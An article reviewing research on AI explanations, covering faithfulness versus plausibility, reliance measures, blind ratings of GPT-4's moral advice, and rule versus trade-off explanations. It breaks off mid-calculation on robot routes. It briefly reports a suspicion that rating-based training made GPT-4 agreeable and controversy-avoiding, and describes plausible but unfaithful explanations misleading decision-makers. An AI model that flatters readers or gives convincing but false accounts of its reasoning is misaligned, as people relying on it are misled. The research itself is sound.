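# Evaluating explanations of AI decisions: quality, truthfulness and trust

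## What it means for an explanation to be good

An explanation of an AI decision is the set of reasons a person receives for one output of an AI system, such as a refused loan or a suggested diagnosis. The reasons may come from the system itself, a second program, or an employee who writes the decision letter. Researchers who build and test such explanations call their field explainable AI, or XAI. Many of their methods highlight the words or parts of an image that most influenced an output, and language models now write reasons in prose.

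People want explanations of AI decisions for different purposes. A loan applicant may want to know what to change before applying again. A doctor has to decide whether to follow a suggested diagnosis, and a court may need to know whether a decision was lawful. The same explanation can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, so calling it "good" means little without specifying the purpose.

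In a hypothetical case, a bank's program turns down a loan application. The applicant might receive a rule-based explanation, which gives a condition that was enough to settle the decision, such as "income below the threshold". Or she might receive a trade-off explanation, which lists factors for and against approval and how the system weighed them, such as "steady income, outweighed by high debt and a short credit history". She can learn exactly what would have to change from the rule. The trade-off explanation covers more of her finances but doesn't show how much less debt would have been enough.

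### Convincing and true

Which letter is better depends partly on how the program reached its answer, which she cannot tell from either letter. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work on language-processing systems had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what determined the output.

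Suppose the program has a hard cut-off at a yearly income of £30,000 and the applicant earns £29,800. The explanation "income below the threshold" is then perfectly faithful. But a £200 shortfall may strike her as a silly reason to refuse anyone, so the explanation's plausibility is low. She would probably find the trade-off letter more convincing, but it would be false, because debt and credit history played no part in the decision.

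If the program instead added up points, giving her some for her income and taking away more for her debt and short history, the trade-off letter would be the faithful one. She may still find the rule more convincing because it is short and definite. But if she believed it, she could find a better-paid job, apply again and get the same answer.

Neither property depends on whether the refusal was right. If the program refuses people because of their postcode, a letter that gives the postcode as the reason is faithful, even if the policy is bad.

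Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples of explanatory text. Nothing in that training ties the component's sentences to what the model did. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of the reasons, and takes the account for the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up to their paper, describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and concludes that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

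Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. A letter that mentions debt and credit history but omits a tiny deduction for a recent change of address is arguably faithful enough, unless that deduction changed the result.

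### Trust and reliance

So far, the reader of the explanation has only had to decide whether to believe it. Often she also has to act, as when a loan officer sees the program's recommendation and then makes the decision herself. Two more terms matter here, and people frequently confuse them.

Trust is a person's stated or felt willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, either following or overriding it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who does not trust her bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still her best option.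 Someone can also trust an adviser in general but think he is wrong this time. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

More reliance is not better in itself. It depends on whether the advice was right, which gives four possible outcomes:

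| | The person follows the advice | The person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Appropriate reliance (right decision) | Underreliance (wrong decision) |
| The AI is wrong | Overreliance (wrong decision) | Appropriate reliance (right decision) |

Appropriate reliance, then, means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. (The table assumes a yes-or-no decision, so that overriding wrong advice always lands on the right answer.)

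### Two ratios

A simple tally of these outcomes has a weakness. When the officer and the program both say "refuse", and both are right, the tally records appropriate reliance, although the officer may have ignored the program altogether. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, since only there can an observer tell whom the person relied on. This yields two ratios:

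Relative AI reliance = (person wrong at first, AI right, person switches) ÷ (all cases with the person wrong at first and the AI right)

Relative self-reliance = (person right at first, AI wrong, person holds firm) ÷ (all cases with the person right at first and the AI wrong)

Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

A worked example with invented figures shows the reason for keeping two numbers. In one case, a loan officer reviews 100 applications with only a recommendation for each. In the other, the same officer reviews the same applications with an explanation next to each recommendation.

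| Officer's first decision | AI's advice | Cases | Final decision matches the AI, no explanation | Final decision matches the AI, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 74 | 82 |

With explanations, the officer agrees with the program in 82 cases instead of 74. Relative AI reliance rises from 40% (8/20) to 60% (12/20). Relative self-reliance falls from 70% to 50%, because the officer now holds firm against wrong advice in only 10 of 20 cases instead of 14. The number of right final decisions stays at 72 (50 + 8 + 14 without explanations, 50 + 12 + 10 with them). The explanations made the officer more compliant but no more accurate, so a bank that tracked only agreement would wrongly conclude that they had worked.

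A similar effect occurs in real people. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 24.6% for the drop in relative self-reliance.

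An explanation can improve how people use a program's advice without raising their trust in it. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program that was right on half of the chosen reviews. One group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the program. Relative AI reliance, which measures how often people accept good advice, was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance, which measures how often they reject bad advice, was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it, a gap well within chance. The highlighting therefore seems to have produced a real but modest gain, since people accepted more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40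 with it, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the gain.

Judging explanations only by how accurate people's decisions are can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which a program is right on seven of ten decisions. Someone who follows every recommendation gets seven right, and someone who overrides every one gets three. Anything that makes people follow this program more often therefore tends to raise their accuracy, even if they have learned nothing about when it errs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how to check for this. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it was broken down into parts. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice,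 and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The gain is therefore not evidence that the explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

A drawback of Schemmer's ratios is that they require people to make a first decision alone. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the start, and that people who have already committed to an answer may anchor on it.

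Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it by people's behavior. Sixteen reported plain accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight underreliance. In 20 of the experiments, people made a decision before seeing the AI's advice and another afterward. Twenty used lay participants or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise.

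Researchers even calculate overreliance in different ways. The invented officer, working without explanations, followed 16 of the program's 30 wrong recommendations, or 53%. Schemmer and colleagues would leave out the ten cases where she had already made the same mistake on her own, which means she gave way in 6 of 20 cases, or 30%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides those six cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%. Overreliance rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare without knowing the denominators.

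### Three kinds of test

Researchers can ask readers to rate an explanation, test its faithfulness to the model, or measure its effect on people's decisions, and these tests can favor different explanations. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three popular methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that an image classifier used. The 166 participants reported no difference in trust or satisfaction between the methods. Grad-CAM helped participants most in judging how the classifier would perform, which is close to a measure of decisions but not a direct one. Guided Backpropagation did best on a set of mathematical scores that included faithfulness.

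Reader ratings measure plausibility and related qualities such as clarity and satisfaction, so they are the right tool for finding out what people find convincing or helpful. In a blind rating, readers do not know who or what wrote the text, so the author's reputation cannot sway them. Ratings cannot establish faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A high rating may not even be good evidence of quality. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations raise user satisfaction whether or not they are correct, which makes "better than no explanation" a very low standard.

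*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared how well people could predict an AI's decisions with whether they felt they understood it. Two hundred participants had to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A heat map was supposed to show which part of each curve decided the classification, and it overlapped with the part that actually did by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants with fully correct maps predicted 69% of the classifications, while those with the least correct maps predicted 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet 37% of the participants with the least correct maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct maps.

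Tests of faithfulness probe the model without involving the reader, for instance by changing the applicant's income and checking whether the refusal stands. They can catch an explanation that names the wrong factor. But no one can observe a large model's reasoning directly, so every such test is a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Passing a test also does little to show that an explanation is useful to people. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, only 23 of the 51 participants with fully correct maps got at least 16 of 20 predictions right. The task was deliberately artificial, with abstract curves and a made-up classifier, so the exact figures may not carry over, but inaccurate explanations cannot account for these participants'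 errors.

The four outcomes and the two ratios measure how an explanation affects decisions, which is probably what matters most for a hospital or a bank. They do not show whether the explanation was true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

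Measuring decisions this way also requires knowing the correct answer, such as whether the loan would have gone bad or the review was fake. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly studied reliance on AI in classification tasks with fixed answers, while the output of generative AI often has no fixed answer to compare it with. When a person asks a chatbot whether to report a friend's misconduct, there may be no agreed fact that would show the advice to be right, so a study of such advice has to depend much more on what its readers think of it.

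## Blind ratings of moral advice from people and machines

Researchers who compare a chatbot's moral advice with a person's usually ask readers which they think is better. They hide who wrote the advice because many people have an opinion about machine advice before they read any, and that opinion would affect their ratings if the advice were labeled. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) showed 219 people dilemmas from a newspaper's ethics column, without any advice, and asked whether they would rather hear from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. The participants chose the AI in only 27.4% of cases.

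Three studies compared people with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) and *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared the models with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with undergraduates. The models and their scores are now well out of date, but anyone who runs a blind rating today faces the same choices as these researchers.

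### Setting up the comparison

Researchers first choose the questions. Terwiesch and Meincke took 20 dilemmas that "The Ethicist" ran between May and August 2023. The training data for their version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021, so it could not have included Appiah's replies. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data covers at least part of the period when the columns used by Dillion's team appeared, so it may include some of the originals. Aharoni and colleagues instead used ten short descriptions of bad behavior. Five were moral offenses, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

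Next, the researcher has to collect answers to the same question from people and the machine, and needs a rule for which answers to keep. Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and asked GPT-4 the same question. Two trained raters chose the best student answers, while the researchers used GPT-4's first attempt. This selection favored the humans, which makes a result in the AI's favor harder to dismiss.

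In a blind rating, the text must not reveal whether a person or a machine wrote it. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, removed phrases such as "I am a chatbot" and "I am an advice columnist" from the answers they compared. Aharoni and colleagues cut "In my opinion", which opened almost every GPT-4 answer. They also corrected the grammar in both the human and the GPT-4 answers. This removed another clue, since readers tend to take typing errors as a sign of a human author.

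Length and style are harder to control. Without a limit, GPT-4 wrote much more than the students, so Aharoni and colleagues told it to stay under 600 characters. Its answers still averaged 405 characters against the students' 324, a quarter longer, and the team accepted the difference because they wanted answers typical of the model. Terwiesch and Meincke went further, giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his style and adjusting their instructions until the format matched. GPT-4's advice then averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343. Matching the text this way comes closer to comparing the advice itself, but nobody outside the experiment would receive such text. Leaving the style alone shows how readers respond to a chatbot as they would normally meet it, though they may prefer its answers for the prose rather than the advice.

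The researcher then randomizes the order of the questions and which author's text appears on the left. Otherwise, a rater who is tired or habitually prefers the first text could unintentionally favor one author.

Raters can score one text at a time or choose between two. Terwiesch and Meincke used both methods, with different raters. Some saw a dilemma and one piece of advice and scored the advice's usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw two pieces of advice on the same dilemma and picked the more useful one. Choosing is easier than scoring because a rater doesn't have to decide what a 5 means. But a choice doesn't show how good the texts are or how much they differ in quality, since a rater who finds both excellent and a rater who finds both useless may pick the same one.

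Finally, once the ratings are finished, the researcher asks raters where they think the texts came from. Asking earlier would suggest to them that a machine may be involved. Aharoni and colleagues first asked who had written the passages, offering high school students, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students or "some other source" as answers. They then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked which one. Researchers can use the first question to learn whether anyone suspected a machine while rating, and the second to learn whether raters can identify the machine's text once they know there is one.

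### Do the raters agree?

An average score can hide raters who disagree about nearly everything, so researchers also measure inter-rater agreement. The plain percentage of matching answers is misleading, because two people ticking boxes at random will match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters gave the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance.

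Suppose two raters sort 100 pieces of advice into "sound" and "unsound" (the figures are invented):

| | Rater B: sound | Rater B: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: sound | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater A: unsound | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 75 items, so pₒ = 0.75. By chance, both would say "sound" in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of cases and "unsound" in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, so pₑ = 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. Their agreement is only 15 percentage points higher than chance alone would produce.

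Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item falls into one category. If each rater calls 90 of the 100 pieces sound and they agree on 84, chance agreement is already 82%, and kappa is only 0.11. For scores on a scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Aharoni and colleagues used weighted kappa when two trained coders sorted participants' comments into themes. Only one theme, whether the computer's text seemed rational or emotional, reached moderate agreement (0.65), and the researchers dropped the others from the analysis.

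How much raters agree can depend heavily on the task. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether language models act on false information, but they also had people judge how trustworthy some machine-written claims would seem to an average reader. Two raters scored 180 claims from 1 to 5 without knowing which program had written each one. They gave the same score to 46.1% of the claims, for a kappa of 0.351. In a second task, two raters saw 200 pairs of claims and said which was more trustworthy, or called it a tie. They agreed on 87% of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.786. Kappa corrects for chance matches, which were more likely in the second task because there were fewer answers to choose from (about 39% against 17%, working back from the kappas). The raters seem to have found it easier to compare two claims than to score one.

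The scores also show why a small panel is risky. One rater's average was 3.53 and the other's was 2.75, a gap of 0.78 points. The difference Kanaan and colleagues were looking for, between claims that an AI judge had accepted and claims it had rejected, was 0.29 points. Both raters scored every claim, so their different standards affected both groups of claims alike. If each rater had scored only one group, the gap between the raters could have hidden the difference between the claims or reversed it. A panel of hundreds would average out such differences between raters, but with two or three people the result depends a good deal on who they are.

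Low agreement about moral advice can come from raters' different moral views rather than a fault in the measurement. For example, two readers may disagree about whether a woman should leave her husband because they disagree about marriage. Raters who agree can still be wrong, since they may all overlook the same thing.

Readers can also mistake other reliability figures for agreement. Aharoni and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82 for their quality ratings. This means that ratings on their ten questions were correlated, so people who found GPT-4's answers more intelligent also tended to find them fairer and more trustworthy. It doesn't mean that different people preferred the same answers.

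### The Ethicist studies

Terwiesch and Meincke recruited three panels. The first was 100 people from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take surveys. The second was 90 MBA students at the Wharton School. The third was 18 experts: 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, each of whom received $250. All the panelists imagined being the person who had written to the column.

| Panel | Average usefulness of Appiah's advice (1–7) | Average usefulness of GPT-4's advice (1–7) | How often raters who saw both chose GPT-4's |
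|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The two authors' scores are tied in every panel. Among the paired choices, only the online participants' preference for GPT-4 is statistically significant. The same kind of rater therefore had a mild preference when the two appeared side by side, despite seeing no difference when scoring them separately.

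The tie in scores is mostly evidence that the two were about equal, rather than a sign that the study was too small to tell them apart. Meincke and colleagues later reanalyzed the data from all three panels together, and their 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 0.26 points for Appiah to one of 0.48 points for GPT-4 on a seven-point scale, so a large advantage for either is unlikely. The experts' choices are less conclusive, because the reanalysis implies that such experts could choose GPT-4 anywhere from about 34% to 75% of the time. The panel therefore shows only that a dozen experts did not clearly prefer the philosopher, not that experts have no preference.

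One of the dilemmas came from a man whose trust fund pays him $25,000 a month. His spouse of ten years, a doctor who works long hours, thinks he is a consultant. GPT-4's reply has the form of a trade-off explanation. It weighs his possible reason for keeping quiet, that he wanted to be loved for himself, against the fact that his spouse never had the chance to take the money into account when deciding how hard to work. The reply clearly leans toward telling the spouse and calls the conversation "inevitable", but it doesn't directly tell him to have it.

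This vagueness may have reduced support for the model's advice. In a new experiment with the same 20 dilemmas, Meincke and colleagues compared how often people wanted AI advice before seeing any with how often others preferred it after reading both replies. The AI did better among those who had read the replies for most dilemmas, but worse for four, including whether to move unattended beach gear and whether to pay admission to a historical site with Confederate links. In these cases, Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterward, so it is only suggestive.

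The study by Dillion and colleagues was larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 participants rated advice from GPT-4o and the columnist Appiah on 50 dilemmas. Dillion and colleagues found that participants considered GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but there was no significant difference in nuance. The size of the differences is important because a study with 900 raters can detect differences too small to matter to anyone who needs advice. Although the headline refers to "human experts", Appiah was the only person whose advice was used in this comparison.

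### The modified Moral Turing Test

In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a human's. In 2000, Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the judges compare what each says about morality. They noted that a machine could fail this version by being noticeably better than the human, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which the judges say whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

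Aharoni and colleagues surveyed 299 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and 286 of them passed the attention checks. Participants saw ten pairs of answers, each with one answer by a student and one by GPT-4. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which author was more virtuous or which answer they agreed with more, and could also say they had no preference.

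GPT-4 passed the comparative test. The researchers scored each question from −10 to +10, where −10 meant a participant had preferred GPT-4 in all ten pairs. The averages were −2.96 for intelligence, −2.40 for rationality, −2.10 for agreement and −1.54 for trustworthiness. Ratings of compassion were even, at 0.01, and ratings of bias and emotionality did not clearly differ.

The median score for overall quality was −1.40, so the typical participant preferred GPT-4 only slightly. Someone who preferred GPT-4 in five pairs and the student in four, with no preference in the last, would score −1. Aharoni and colleagues call the effect large, which is true in the sense that most participants favored GPT-4.

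GPT-4 failed the other test. Once participants knew that each pair contained a computer's answer, the median participant identified it in seven pairs out of ten. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a case of arson to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a store.

GPT-4 had weak competition, which limits what the comparative result shows. The human answers were the best from 68 beginners in philosophy, and each was only a few sentences long. On the robbery, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy and was perpetuating a cycle of addiction and harm. Both answers condemn him, and readers already believe armed robbery is wrong, so raters were largely comparing how well each answer was expressed. A fair summary is that GPT-4 explains obvious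 wrongs better than students in their first philosophy course do, which is a much smaller claim than that it is good at moral reasoning.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest using philosophy graduate students or faculty as a harder comparison. The Ethicist studies come close to this by comparing AI with Appiah. The AI's lead over him was slight or absent, but those studies also used longer texts and more difficult questions, so the choice of opponent may not fully explain the result.

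### Is it only style?

A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to the way the model writes. Aharoni's own data make this plausible. GPT-4's answers were longer, and when participants later said how the two sets of answers differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. The model's lead was also greatest on intelligence and rationality, and absent on compassion. Formal prose could produce this pattern. (So could better reasoning, unfortunately.)

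In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two models in the older GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, raters agreed more with the models than with the humans. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten davinci-002's answers and add typing errors to match the style of the human answers. After this change, raters no longer agreed more with the model than with the humans.

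Two problems weaken this apparently strong support for the style explanation. First, the clear preference had been for davinci-003, whose answers nobody rewrote. The preference for davinci-002 was weaker and not statistically significant even before the rewriting. Second, shortening an answer can remove reasons, so the rewritten answers may also have been worse in substance.

Two studies' results don't fit the simplest version of the objection, that people just like longer and tidier answers. Garcia and colleagues found that length, typing errors and use of the first person strongly affected whether raters thought a person had written an answer, but mostly did not predict whether they agreed with it. Terwiesch and Meincke's online participants preferred GPT-4's advice after the researchers had matched its format to Appiah's and had it imitate his style. Matching is never perfect, though,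 and GPT-4 could have been imitating Appiah in a more agreeable voice than his own.

Style probably explains some of GPT-4's lead over the students, but nobody has shown how much. A better test would have people rate the same argument written in two styles, and two different arguments written in the same style, to see which change affects the ratings. Even this would not fully separate style from argument because, as Aharoni and colleagues note, readers infer what an author means, and how good the point is, partly from the choice of words.

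### When raters guess the source

A study may not be blind if raters recognize the machine's text while they are rating it. In Aharoni's study, most raters seem not to have recognized it. Before the reveal, only seven participants (2.5%) said that a machine had written some of the passages, while more than half (153) credited undergraduates. The share who suspected a machine may be higher, because the question listed three human groups and participants had to write in "AI" under "some other source". But 2.5% is far below the 80% who could pick out the computer more than half the time once they knew it was there.

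Terwiesch and Meincke were less successful at keeping raters blind. Some of their experts and MBA students wrote that they suspected AI, and the researchers concluded that most had worked out the design by the time they finished. They argue that this need not have biased the ratings, because people probably began to suspect AI when the survey asked about ChatGPT use, which was after they had given their ratings. Almost all of the experts also said it was hard to guess which answers came from AI.

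Raters may also mark down whichever answer they think is AI-written, even if their guess is wrong or random. Garcia and colleagues asked raters to identify the author of each answer and to say whether they agreed with it. Raters correctly identified the author in 64% of cases for davinci-002 and 71% for davinci-003. Overall, they agreed less with answers they believed were AI-written, regardless of who had written them.

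However, nobody had assigned these beliefs at random. A rater who dislikes an answer may conclude that a machine wrote it, in which case the disagreement causes the guess rather than the reverse. If raters can tell who wrote the answers, dropping those who guessed correctly may not fix the study, because the dropped raters may have different preferences from the rest. To measure how beliefs about the author affect ratings, researchers have to control those beliefs.

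### Changing only the label

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 505 people to five groups, which all read comments on news stories from the same pool. One group was told that a human had written the comments, and another that an AI had. Two groups were told that a human and an AI had written them together, with the human leading in one case and the AI in the other. The last group was told nothing about the author. People with AI assistance had actually written all the comments. Each participant read 32 comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Participants rated how logical each comment was and, at the end, how much they trusted the commenter, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

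| What participants read about the author | Trust in the commenter | Rated logic of the fallacious comments |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| Nothing | 2.83 | 2.40 |

Labelling comments "human" rather than "AI" raised trust by about three quarters of a point. Comments without fallacies received about the same logic score (3.84 on average) whatever the label, but participants who believed that a human had written the comments rated the fallacious ones much more leniently. They also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests that they were reading less critically.

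The group without a label had the lowest ratings, close to those of the "AI" group. This suggests that blind rating mainly removes a bonus that people give to human authors, rather than a penalty they impose on machines. However, people who read anonymous comments online in 2026 may assume that a machine wrote them, which would produce the same result.

Moral advice seems to show a similar but smaller effect. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, one group read replies by Appiah and GPT-4 with the authors named, and another read the same replies without names. The first group chose GPT-4's advice 46.8% of the time and the second 53.7%, so removing the names changed a narrow preference for Appiah into a narrow preference for GPT-4. Without names, the estimated usefulness of Appiah's advice fell from 5.18 to 4.94, while GPT-4's rose from 4.90 to 5.05, a change too small to be statistically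 clear. Anonymity again seems to have lowered the human author's ratings more than it raised the machine's.

Nahar and colleagues also had three language models rate the comments, and the labels made little difference to the models' ratings. The main reason to run a blind rating is to learn what people find convincing, so model ratings can't replace human ones, even though using them could avoid the problem with labels.

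### From "rated better" to "reasons better"

Blind ratings carry some information about the quality of reasoning. Nahar's participants who saw no label gave the fallacious comments 2.40 for logic, well below the sound ones, so ordinary readers can notice a bad argument when nothing about the author distracts them. But these participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and were asked about logic. Terwiesch and Meincke asked how useful the advice was, and readers can find advice useful because it is kind or because it recommends what they already planned to do. Several of Aharoni's questions were about the author's character.

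The ratings are especially weak evidence when a chatbot wrote the advice, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Terwiesch and Meincke suspect that GPT-4's training made it agreeable and inclined to avoid controversy, and that this may account for its strong scores. Averaging the ratings weakens the evidence further. Terwiesch and Meincke point out that advice offering a new view of a dilemma may strike some readers as brilliant and others as useless, and would then score lower on average than a bland reply that everyone gives a 5. For someone who can easily ignore bad advice, one brilliant reply and one useless one might be better than two bland ones.

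The tasks also leave out much of what moral reasoning involves. Someone who writes to "The Ethicist" has already decided which facts to mention, so neither Appiah nor GPT-4 had to work out what mattered in a messy situation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that this problem is widespread, because most evaluations check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully curated scenarios. In both the 2023 Ethicist study and Aharoni's experiment, GPT-4 also gave only one reply per question, and no one could ask a follow-up. A person who understands why secrecy about money harms a marriage should be able to say what would change if the spouse also had a secret account, but readers can't tell from one polished reply whether its author could do that.

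A high rating also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. The doctor's long hours could have decided GPT-4's verdict on the trust fund or made no difference to it.

The three studies suggest that people who don't know who wrote the moral advice they are reading find advice from a GPT-4-era model about as good as a well-known columnist's, and better than a beginner's. The ratings measure how plausible the advice seemed, but they don't show what people liked about it, because the two texts in each pair differed in author, wording and reasons. To learn which kind of reason people prefer, researchers have to keep the rest of the advice as similar as they can and vary only the reasons, for instance by having the same adviser cite a rule in one version and weigh the outcomes in another.

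## Stating a rule or stating a trade-off: insulin advice and robot routes

Researchers who want to vary only the reasons need to know exactly how a rule differs from a trade-off. The two loan letters showed the difference only roughly. A rule and a trade-off can each be stated more precisely, so that a reader can work out what would have changed the decision.

### The two forms

The condition in a rule-based explanation usually compares one factor with a threshold:

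If x > t, then the output is A.

Here x is the value of the factor, such as the minutes of exercise a patient is planning, and t is the threshold. A contrastive rule also gives the condition for a different output. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, give the example of a program that advises a lower insulin dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. (A reader still can't tell what it would advise at 20.)

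Some rules hold whatever else is true of a case. A bank with a hard cut-off, for example, refuses everyone below the threshold. Other rules hold only as long as the rest of the case stays the same, and readers can easily mistake these for the first kind. Anchors, a method for extracting rules from a model's behavior, therefore reports the precision and coverage of each rule. Precision is the share of cases meeting the rule's condition in which the model gives the same output, and coverage is the share of all cases that meet the condition. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used Anchors to explain loan decisions and set the required precision at 95%, which still leaves room for exceptions.

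A full trade-off explanation gives the factors, their weights and the alternatives that the program rejected. For a program that picks the cheapest option, the calculation is a weighted sum:

Total cost = (k₁ × q₁) + (k₂ × q₂) + … + (kₙ × qₙ)

Each q is the amount of one factor, such as minutes of delay, and each k is its weight, or cost per unit. The program calculates the total cost of every option and chooses the lowest. The weights determine how much of one factor the program will trade for another. If a minute of delay costs $2 and a collision costs $20, the program will accept up to ten minutes of delay to avoid one collision. The rejected alternatives matter because the chosen option's total doesn't show what the program gave up.

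### Two routes through a building

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, describe a robot that has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing people. Suppose it can take a direct route through some offices or a detour around them (the figures are invented):

| | Direct route | Detour | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
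| Travel time | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | $2 per minute |
| Expected collisions | 0.6 | 0.2 | $20 per collision |
| Intrusion on people | 5 points | 1 point | $1 per point |

The totals are:

Direct route: (2 × 10) + (20 × 0.6) + (1 × 5) = 20 + 12 + 5 = $37

Detour: (2 × 15) + (20 × 0.2) + (1 × 1) = 30 + 4 + 1 = $35

If the robot takes the detour, a trade-off explanation would be that the direct route would save five minutes but add 0.4 expected collisions and four points of intrusion, and that the time saved is not worth the added risk and disturbance.

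Now suppose the robot's owner halves the weight on collisions to $10:

Direct route: 20 + 6 + 5 = $31

Detour: 30 + 2 + 1 = $33
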